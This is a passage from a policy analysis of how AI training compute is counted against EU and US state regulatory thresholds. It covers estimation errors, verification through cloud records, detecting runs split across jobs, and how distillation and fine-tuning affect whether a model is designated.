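At 19% they perform 9.8 × 10^24, which is just below the EU threshold.

| Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 20% | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 3.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

According to Erben and colleagues, utilization in language model training is usually between 20% and 60%. An estimate of total compute based only on the number of chips and the length of the run is therefore uncertain by a factor of three. A developer's report of 19% could be accurate, but it would be unusually low for such expensive equipment, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for the logs.

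Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the gap varied widely between models. The Commission lets providers use either method, or any other that is accurate enough, so a developer near the threshold could pick the one that gives the lower figure.

Erben and colleagues would instead require both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the architecture method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the hardware method gives 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold. But the annex to their report recommends the harmonic mean, a slightly lower average, which is 9.9 × 10^24 and puts the same model below the threshold. A rule like this would need to specify which average to use.

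### Honest error and the 30% margin

The European Commission asks providers for a compute estimate that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must also record their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Some allowance for error is unavoidable because developers must make their first estimate before training begins.

Near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the margin is wide enough to affect whether a developer must notify the Commission. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. Only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 guarantees that the true figure is under the threshold. The guidelines do not require notification when only the upper end of the developer's range is above the threshold. Requiring it would cover models that are above the threshold despite a lower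 estimate, but it would also cover some that are below.

Two estimates that differ by the average factor of 1.4 can both be within 30% of the truth, but if they differ by a factor of two, at least one must be off by more than 30%. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the methods' estimates differed by up to a factor of two when some inputs had to be guessed.

Mistakes can also raise the total. The Commission gives the six-operations formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each of 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that entered all 600 billion in the formula would get 5.4 × 10^25, fifteen times the correct figure.

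A regulator can learn more from a developer's early compute forecasts for several models than from a single forecast. An honest developer's forecasts should turn out too high about as often as too low. If a developer's forecasts are always too low by enough to delay notification, the regulator should look more closely at its method.

### Failed runs and number formats

Developers run many experiments before and while training a large model. The Commission does not count compute spent on testing a model or on work, such as exploratory research, that helps only through what people learn from it. Erben and colleagues also exclude abandoned branches of training, because these do not contribute to the finished model's parameters.

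Compute from an abandoned run counts toward the total if the developer reuses the run's parameters. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP on a run before abandoning it. If the developer then continues from a copy saved during that run, the compute used up to that copy counts. None of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP counts if the developer starts again from random parameters. An auditor therefore needs to know which parameters the final run started from, and the developer's record of saved copies should show this.

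Hardware failures matter much less. When a chip breaks, the developer returns to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. A hardware estimate counts both the lost work and the repeat, although the lost work never reached the final model. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, yet Erben and colleagues estimate that failures reduced utilization by only about 1%.

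Number formats can cause larger errors. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles its speed. The Commission counts every operation equally in any format. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well even when their number formats differ.

A developer could undercount its compute by using the wrong rated speed in the hardware formula. A chip rated at 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers can perform about 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. If the 10,000 chips in the example used 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization, they performed 4.1 × 10^25 operations, but using the 16-bit speed would count only half of them. When a run mixes formats and the developer cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the speed of the smallest format, which overstates compute rather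 than understating it.

They are less consistent about experimental models with one-bit parameters. For these they suggest that the six in the architecture formula could fall to as little as 0.16. But they derive that number from the energy each operation uses, while their annex says to count all operations equally. With 0.16 in place of six, a model that used 10^26 operations by a plain count would be counted as using only 2.7 × 10^24.

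The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, while the state laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations" and so also cover training with whole numbers. This difference matters little while developers train mainly with floating-point numbers, but the Commission may have to address it if they switch to integers.

### Checking a declared total

A provider that notifies the Commission must report its compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated it. The underlying data can be more informative than the total because the two methods use different records. If the model in the hardware example has 200 billion parameters, 40% utilization implies about 17 trillion training tokens and 19% implies about 8 trillion. A developer that understated its utilization would therefore also have to understate the size of its dataset or model. Energy use provides a third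 check because it indicates how many hours the chips ran.

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That test would expose a large misstatement, but it is far too loose near a threshold. Reporting 19% utilization instead of 40% understates total compute by a factor of 2.1, barely more than honest estimates can differ. They also acknowledge that all these data come from the developer, so a consistent set of false figures could pass.

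Cloud companies keep billing records that the developer does not control. These show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the customer's compute. In the example, 10,000 chips could have performed at most 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. The bill would prove that the developer could have passed 10^25, but not that it did. To narrow the range, the Commission would need measurements of how busy the chips were, which some cloud companies already collect.

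The legal obstacles are greater than the technical ones. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments, especially the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company to confirm its figures. Cloud records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or belong to the same group.

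A model's test results offer a way to check its declared compute without access to records. Estimates like Epoch AI's are too rough to settle a case near the threshold, but they could show that a model declared at 5 × 10^24 performs like models trained with 10^26. Better algorithms or data might explain the difference, so the result would justify questions rather than a penalty.

Employees may be the best source of evidence that a developer deliberately understated its compute. Because computing is expensive, developers keep careful internal records of what they use, and a false figure given to the regulator would contradict those records. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese news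 outlet Yicai. Companies that build on a model can file complaints through a separate channel.

Audits add little here, because a developer that wrongly places itself below 10^26 would not commission the yearly audit that Illinois requires.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

A developer that declares nothing gives the regulator no figure to check. It may be hiding the run, but it may also have miscounted or believe that the law doesn't apply, for example because it uses the model only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the AI Act can cover models that are never released to the public.

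To find such runs, a regulator has to start from the computers. Erben and colleagues describe two approaches. One is to require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, and the people who ultimately own those customers, as banks do under anti-money-laundering law. The other is for regulators to keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners, based on public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images or energy data.

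President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, took a similar approach and shows how hard it is to choose the limit. Companies had to report clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, equal to 100,000 of the example's chips. The 10,000-chip cluster would have been exempt, yet at 40% utilization it would pass the EU's threshold in 29 days. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on only 2,048 chips. At the example's speed and utilization, such a cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in less than five months.

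A map for the EU threshold would therefore have to cover many more clusters than a map for a 10^26 threshold. It would also show only who could have trained a designated model, because the owner of a large cluster may be using it to answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

### Detecting compute structuring

The most detailed proposal for finding divided runs is by Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They consider work that a customer divides into successive jobs, work that it runs in parallel at several sites, and training that it disguises as something else. Their method rests on five assumptions:

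- fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of the most advanced models;
- these companies can measure each job's chips, duration and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data;
- they verify who their customers are;
- they share information about large jobs with one another or with a central authority;
- developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The cloud company first sorts individual jobs using three limits, on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because several jobs may add up to one run. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

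The method then adds up a customer's possible training jobs that follow one another, and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to finish a run above the threshold in a reasonable time, it marks the customer for inspection. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would catch the three stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the developer had used a different cloud company for each.

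Parallel jobs are detectable because the sites have to synchronize their copies of the model. In ordinary training, they exchange an update about as large as the model after every batch of data. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, an update is about 200 gigabytes. Training it on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million takes over 900,000 updates. Newer methods have reduced this traffic by a factor of about 500, but the sites would still exchange a total of about 375 terabytes over the run, sent at regular intervals.

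Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job cannot reduce the operations it needs. A developer can add misleading activity, but the job will still exceed the limits. This argument is convincing for total operations but weaker for data traffic, which better training methods can reduce.

Seferis and Fist recognize that their method could fail mainly if developers learn to train parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end, because the sites would then have little to exchange. When they wrote, researchers had shown low-traffic training only for models of up to about a billion parameters, on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist recommend that governments follow this research closely and, if it succeeds, consider chips that can certify what they have computed.

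Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real or simulated jobs, so its false alarm rate is still unknown. A company that runs a popular chatbot uses a lot of compute on fast, well-connected chips, so its ordinary business could look like training. Seferis and Fist accept such errors because they expect few customers to be large enough to be inspected.

That expectation is reasonable at 10^26 FLOP but less so at the EU's threshold of 10^25. They would set the speed limit so low that a developer staying under it would need at least three years for a run. Completing 10^25 FLOP in three years takes about 10^17 operations per second, which some 260 of the chips in the example can deliver at 40% utilization. Many companies rent that many chips. A run of that size also doesn't need one of the world's ten largest cloud companies, as DeepSeek's cluster shows.

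The assumption about sharing information is the furthest from being met. Without a common authority, each company can add up only the jobs it hosts. Even with one, a developer's total would be too low if identity checks failed to link related firms that appear as separate customers. The method also does not cover developers that train in their own data centers, unless they have to report in the same way.

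### Duties that begin below the threshold

Some EU duties apply before a model reaches 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins, when they are already reserving chips. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is below, they must keep monitoring their actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists. A developer that planned for 8 × 10^24 FLOP but trained past the threshold therefore can't use its honest original estimate as an excuse for not notifying. California's "intends to use" wording has a similar effect.

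The EU's documentation duty begins far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The provider must then record the compute, training time and energy used, and supply these records if the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, asks for them. The office can examine them if it suspects an undercount. Providers of open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, unless their model poses systemic risk. An open-source developer that wrongly believes its model is below 10^25 FLOP may therefore have no such records, although the Commission still expects it to track its compute.

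Bank regulators know more than the EU's AI Office about the firms just below their cutoff, because large banks report their indicators whether or not they are G-SIBs. An AI developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has to keep its figure on file but doesn't have to send it to anyone. If the EU required a short yearly report from, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP upwards, the AI Office could see whether developers were starting to bunch just below the threshold.

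### Penalties

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and impose a fine. The systemic-risk duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, not the day of the decision. A developer that hides a model for two years may therefore be held responsible for two years of missing risk assessments and security measures.

The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is 3% of that, or €300 million. For a company with €50 million, the fixed maximum of €15 million applies because it is higher than 3% of turnover. That is 30% of the company's turnover, but it is in the same range as the $20 million assumed earlier, for illustration, for a year of compliance. If such a company thought it had a one-in-three chance of being caught, the fine alone might not deter it. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the market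 is probably a stronger threat, especially to a firm with only one product. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is small even for a modest-sized developer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to impose fines, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Undercounting may not be discovered for years, until, for instance, an employee leaves or a cloud company's records come out in a lawsuit, but fines are subject to a five-year time limit. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that under draft rules, six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

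## Does a model distilled from a designated one escape designation?

A distilled model usually escapes designation. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Neither the EU guidelines nor the laws of California and New York add the teacher's training compute to the student's. A student whose own compute stays below the threshold therefore escapes automatic designation, even if its teacher is far above it. The EU does count the compute used to generate the student's training data, which can put the student above the threshold if its developer discards most of that data. New York's original act also covered some distilled models, but the legislature removed that clause in 2026.

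A developer can use distillation to get a more capable model than you would expect from the number of operations used to train it, even if it counts every operation correctly and doesn't split the run.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. In ordinary training, the developer compares those probabilities with the word that came next in a piece of text. If the text is "She poured a cup of tea", training raises the model's probability for "tea" and lowers it for every other word, including "coffee", which would have fitted almost as well.

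A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can use them as the target instead. It runs the same text through the teacher, records the probability of each word, and adjusts the student to match. In both methods, the adjustment to the student's score for a word is proportional to

push = target probability − student's probability

In ordinary training, the target is 100% for the word in the text and 0% for all others, whereas in distillation the target is the probability that the teacher model gives each word.

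| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the text alone | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 50% | 30% | +70 | +20 |
| coffee | 40% | 20% | −20 | +20 |
| water | 10% | 20% | −20 | −10 |
| any other word | 0% | 30% | −30 | −30 |

Training on the text lowers the probability the student assigns to "coffee", and only other sentences that do contain "coffee" will raise it again. The teacher's predictions move it in the right direction immediately. The student therefore needs fewer examples to reach the same accuracy, and each example takes the same number of operations as before.

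A developer that sees only the teacher's text can still distill from it. It sends the teacher many questions, often collecting several answers to each, and discards the answers that are wrong or badly written. It then trains the student on the rest as if they were ordinary text. The student learns less from each word this way, but the text is better than most text on the internet because it is on topic and can include every step of the reasoning.

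Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for the first method. It calls the second "training on synthetic data", meaning data that a model produced. The difference matters for designation because the EU guidelines have separate provisions for each method.

### How close students come to their teachers

DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's compute, according to Epoch AI. To judge a threshold, it is more useful to compare the student's compute with that of an equally good model trained without a teacher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) plots data from one such comparison, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute to reach the same performance.

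The result can be expressed as the compute that a model without a teacher would have needed:

equivalent compute = student's compute / (1 − saving)

A student trained with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP would then perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. The data come from a 2023 study of much smaller models, so the compute saving may differ at this scale.

DeepSeek published a more recent comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used its reasoning model R1 to put together about 800,000 training examples and trained several smaller existing models on them. It also trained one of those models, which has 32 billion parameters, by trial and reward without a teacher.

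| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Same starting model, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger student scored within ten points of R1 on both tests and clearly beat the version trained without a teacher. The smallest student scored far lower, so distillation can't fully make up for a model's small size.

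Student models also tend to do best on the kind of task they were trained for. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after training on synthetic data, which used about 2% of its original compute. They add that small models still seem less flexible than larger ones at reasoning across subjects. A regulator who saw only the mathematics score would overestimate such a model's general ability.

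Distillation also saves less compute when the student has to surpass the designated model rather than just match it. Pistillo and Villalobos review reinforcement learning research in which systems that built on an earlier one needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match it, but only two to five times less to surpass it.

### One student under three counting rules

Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute behind a distilled model: training the student, generating the teacher's outputs, and training the teacher. A rule can count any or all of them.

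Take a teacher that a developer trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. The student has 70 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, so its own training takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The teacher wrote 2 trillion of those tokens. It uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and writing takes only two operations per parameter instead of six, because the teacher has nothing to correct afterwards:

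2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | California and New York, on the most natural reading |
| Student's training and data generation | 5.0 × 10^24 | No | EU guidelines |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 5.5 × 10^25 | Yes | None of these laws |

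Under the first two rules, the student reaches at most half the designation threshold. Under the third, it is well above it, and over 90% of its total comes from a model trained earlier.

### What the EU counts

The European Commission expects developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes the compute for data that the developer generated and then discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

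This can change whether the student exceeds the threshold. If the developer in the example kept only one token in ten, the teacher would have generated 20 trillion tokens to supply the 2 trillion that the student used. Generation would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.22 × 10^25, above the threshold. The student exceeds the threshold once the teacher generates a little over seven tokens for every one that the developer keeps.

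Few developers have published what they spend on generation. Epoch AI estimates that it was about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which it considers a relatively extreme case. The figure in the example is 19%, assuming no output is discarded.

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public text. That reason makes sense for data found on the internet, but the exclusion also covers data that developers generate and publish themselves. If the developer in the last example published its dataset, the count would apparently fall from 1.22 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^24, although the student would be the same. The Commission could close this gap by making developers count any data they generated themselves, whether or not they published it.

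The guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train a teacher. They don't mention the compute a teacher uses to supply probabilities, but the general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so it probably counts. If the teacher in the example supplied probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens, that would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as training the student, and the total would be 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

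Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Commission came out the same year, would count the compute used to generate the teacher's probabilities but not the compute used to generate its text. They reason that a student can use the probabilities only in its own training, while anyone can store the text and train other models on it, as with a dataset written by people. They also doubt that an auditor could find the synthetic text in a dataset or work out which model wrote it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts, and the Commission followed the Act.

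But if a student starts from some of the teacher's own parameters, the guidelines count the compute used to train those parameters, as they do for merged models. The student's total would then include the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, putting it above the threshold.

The law firm DLA Piper read the guidelines differently in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), saying that developers of distilled models have to take into account the compute used to create the original. This reading is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for teacher models, but other parts of the guidelines give it some support. The Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that blur where a model begins and ends, and it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that same model. A company that distilled its own designated model could not be sure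 that the Commission would see the student as a new model.

It is also unclear whether other uses of compute count towards the threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developer used models to generate whole training environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Developers also use models to sort and improve data that people wrote. Both uses improve the student, but the Commission's worked example covers only generated samples. The guidelines explicitly exclude training reward models, which score a student's answers during reinforcement learning, even though the quality of the reward models strongly affects what the student learns.

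### What California and New York count

SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the computing power used for a model's original training run and for the developer's later "material modifications", but neither law's definition mentions synthetic data or distillation. If a student model starts from random parameters, the more natural reading is that only its own training counts, because it has its own original training run. One could still argue that the computing power used to generate its training data also counts, or that the student is a modified version of its teacher.

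With a threshold of 10^26, even the teacher in the example would not be a frontier model in either state. If all the figures were ten times larger, the teacher would be well above the threshold, with about as much compute as Grok 4, but the student would still be below it, at 4.2 × 10^25 on its own or 5.0 × 10^25 including generation.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's final training run cost more than $5 million in compute. It defined distillation as supervised training that uses a larger model, or its output, to produce a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

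This clause would have caught fewer models than it seems to. Erben and colleagues give a cost of roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, so $5 million would have paid for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP student would have cost about $3 million and been exempt, however powerful its teacher. A student as large as its teacher, or noticeably weaker than it, could also have fallen outside the definition, and the act didn't specify how similar their capabilities had to be.

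The duties also applied only to large developers, which the act defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have made a frontier model but had no duties. The clause would mainly have covered leading companies that sold distilled versions of their own models.

The amended law dropped the clause, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms, and the definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contain nothing in its place. When Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements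 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Her objection was to the whole bill, and the amendments addressed it by copying California's approach. The clause seems to have disappeared as part of that change, not because anyone had shown it wouldn't work.

### Proposals to close the gap

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. Regulators could apply the extra duties to every student whose teacher is above the threshold, no matter how little compute the student used. Or they could lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate at up to a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would put the threshold for students at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. In the EU, either remedy would cover the student in the example.

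The lower threshold would also cover a student model whose teacher was just below the cutoff. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and distills it into a second model of about the same size. Neither model reaches 10^25 FLOP by itself, but the second might perform like one that does.

The factor of ten is the weak point of this proposal. It rests mainly on students up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as good. The 60% saving that Pistillo and Villalobos report from a direct comparison is a factor of only 2.5. Using that factor would put the EU threshold for students at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student in the example would be barely above it.

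Regulators would also have to decide how much teacher output a model must be trained on to count as a student. Epoch AI describes distillation as increasingly standard practice at the leading companies, and ordinary web text now includes a lot of AI writing. If any amount of teacher output counted, the lower threshold would soon apply to almost every new model.

Counting the teacher's training compute creates a different problem because it would catch many small, harmless models. Suppose a university trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some of them written by the teacher in the example. Training the model takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold, but adding the teacher's compute brings the total to 5 × 10^25. The university would then have to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents for a model that could run on a phone.

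In late 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos thought the burden on regulators would be manageable, because fewer than 20 organizations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. But they conceded that distillation is cheap enough for many more developers to use. For example, a team of six built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The number of organizations that can train a teacher is therefore a poor guide to how many could train a student.

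A minimum size for students would remove most of these cases. New York's $5 million floor had this purpose, and a floor in FLOP would be easier to apply because it wouldn't change with the price of computing. If the EU counted the teacher's compute only for students above 10^24 FLOP, the student in the example would still be covered, but the university's would not.

With a floor, regulators still don't know how much of the teacher's compute to count. A student that took a thousand answers from a designated model would have the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP added to its total as one that took 2 trillion tokens. Some datasets also draw on many teachers. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert a student's improvement into a share of its teachers' training. The alternative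 is to use the teacher's compute only to decide whether a student is covered, without adding it to the student's total, as New York's clause did.

Epoch AI doubts that counting compute better would be enough, because nobody knows how much each source of compute contributes or how the sources interact. It suggests more research on compute metrics, wider use of capability tests, and rules that apply to uses of AI or to whole companies instead of single models. Epoch AI wrote this with co-authors from Google DeepMind, which such rules would affect. But rules for whole companies are well suited to distillation, because duties on the company that owned the teacher would also cover its students, without anyone having to count compute for each one.

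### Distilling one's own model

Many developers distill their own models because smaller ones are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one, Behemoth. These developers know how much compute the teacher took and how many tokens it generated, so they could easily comply with a rule that counted both. If the teacher is already designated, the developer also has the staff and procedures to assess the student.

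The company's existing duties only partly cover the student. In New York, a large developer's risk framework and its summaries of internal risks would cover a teacher above 10^26 FLOP. But the company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. If the student counts as neither, the company can keep the teacher internal and release the student to millions of people without a report.

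Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a company that trains a teacher model above the threshold, keeps it internal, and sells only a student below the threshold. They think whether this works would depend on how carefully regulators verify compute reports and whether they check for unreleased models. In the EU, the Commission could ask any provider just below the threshold what its model learned from. The answer would reveal an internal teacher more directly than a search for undeclared training runs.

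### Distilling a rival's model

Other developers distill their competitors' models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*.

According to Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July. They are right that it is common, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so distillation can still breach a contract.

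People also disagree about how much distillation helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The scores in DeepSeek's paper show that a teacher model can greatly improve a model that is already good, but DeepSeek owned that teacher.

The dispute is about competition and national security, and its outcome would not affect designation. The EU rules apply to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The count is the same whether or not the teacher's owner agreed to the distillation.

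A rule that counted the teacher would be much harder for an outsider to comply with than for an owner. Public estimates of training compute are so rough that an outsider that estimated its teacher's at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could not be confident that the teacher was above the EU threshold. The outsider might not even know which model had answered its questions, because some services send each question to one of several models.

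Even the EU's present rule is difficult for an outsider to follow, because the compute needed to generate text depends on how many parameters the teacher uses. If the outsider in the example knew only that the teacher used between 50 billion and 500 billion, generating the 2 trillion tokens could have taken from 2 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total would be between 4.4 and 6.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. But if the outsider had generated ten times as many tokens and discarded nine in ten, the total would be between 6.2 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25, and the outsider could not tell whether it had to notify the Commission.

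The teacher's owner has the missing figures. It knows the model's size and training compute, and its billing records show how many tokens each customer received. When the Commission examines a student model trained by another company, it could ask the teacher's owner for these figures, but it would be relying on a competitor that stands to gain if the student is designated.

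## How should compute spent on fine-tuning be counted?

Fine-tuning compute should count toward a model's total, whichever firm does the fine-tuning. The EU guidelines and the laws of California and New York include it when a developer fine-tunes its own model, but it can go uncounted when another firm does. Under the EU guidelines, the second firm normally takes on duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If several firms fine-tune a model in turn, each can stay under that limit while together they more than double the total.

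A plain sum also gives every operation equal weight, although one spent on reinforcement learning can improve the model far more than one spent on first-stage training. Compute used when the finished model answers questions can raise its performance too, but none of the present thresholds counts it.

### From 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth below the EU threshold, and then spends 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning:

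(9 × 10^24) + (2 × 10^24) = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The model exceeds the threshold only if the rule adds the two figures. Whether the rule adds them mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act, because first-stage training then took 90 to 99% of a model's total compute, according to Epoch AI. A model with a first stage of 9 × 10^24 would have used between 9.1 × 10^24 and 10^25 in total.

The clause that set the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not mention fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos thought it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, while Epoch AI describes the order as adding pre-training and fine-tuning compute together. The order's revocation made the question moot. The state laws do mention fine-tuning, as well as reinforcement learning.

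The table applies each rule to the example, with the figures multiplied by ten for the American rules.

| Rule | The developer fine-tunes its own model | Another firm fine-tunes it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Unclear | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Counted; the model is above 10^26 | Counted on one reading, but perhaps neither firm has duties |
| EU guidelines | Counted; the model is above 10^25 | Normally not counted, because 2 is only 22% of 9 |

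California's law leaves a gap because it defines the model and the developer separately. The model's compute total includes the "original training run", and the law does not specify who must have carried it out. But the text published by Counsel Stack defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the cutoff. If one company uses 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result could be a frontier model with no frontier developer, though a court might read the clause differently.

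New York shares California's definition of a frontier model. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that is not law, used nearly the same wording in its July version, counting modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

California's SB 1047, which the Governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a clearer rule for outside firms. It would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model that was already covered. It still would not have covered the model in the example, because the original model was below the cutoff.

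### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that a firm modifying someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant for the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Its "indicative criterion" is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the same fraction as a firm rule, but the guidelines allow a firm to be held responsible for a modification that uses less compute but greatly changes the model.

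If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24, the second firm is not normally a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute. The developer's original model still counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither company has to notify the Commission, although the modified model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train.

If the second firm adds 4 × 10^24, it becomes a provider. Its ordinary documentation only has to cover the modification, including the new training data. It is less clear whether the firm also has systemic-risk duties. The guidelines say it does if the original model was already designated, but their section on modifiers doesn't mention the case where a modification pushes an undesignated model past 10^25. Elsewhere, the guidelines tell providers to count the compute used to produce any parameters they reuse, which would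 bring the total here to 1.3 × 10^25 and make the model designated.

According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, under the Commission's April 2025 draft a modifier could have had systemic-risk duties if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that original and added compute together passed the threshold. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines dropped that rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the section also confirmed that the one-third test never applies to the original provider, whose later training always counts as part of the same model.

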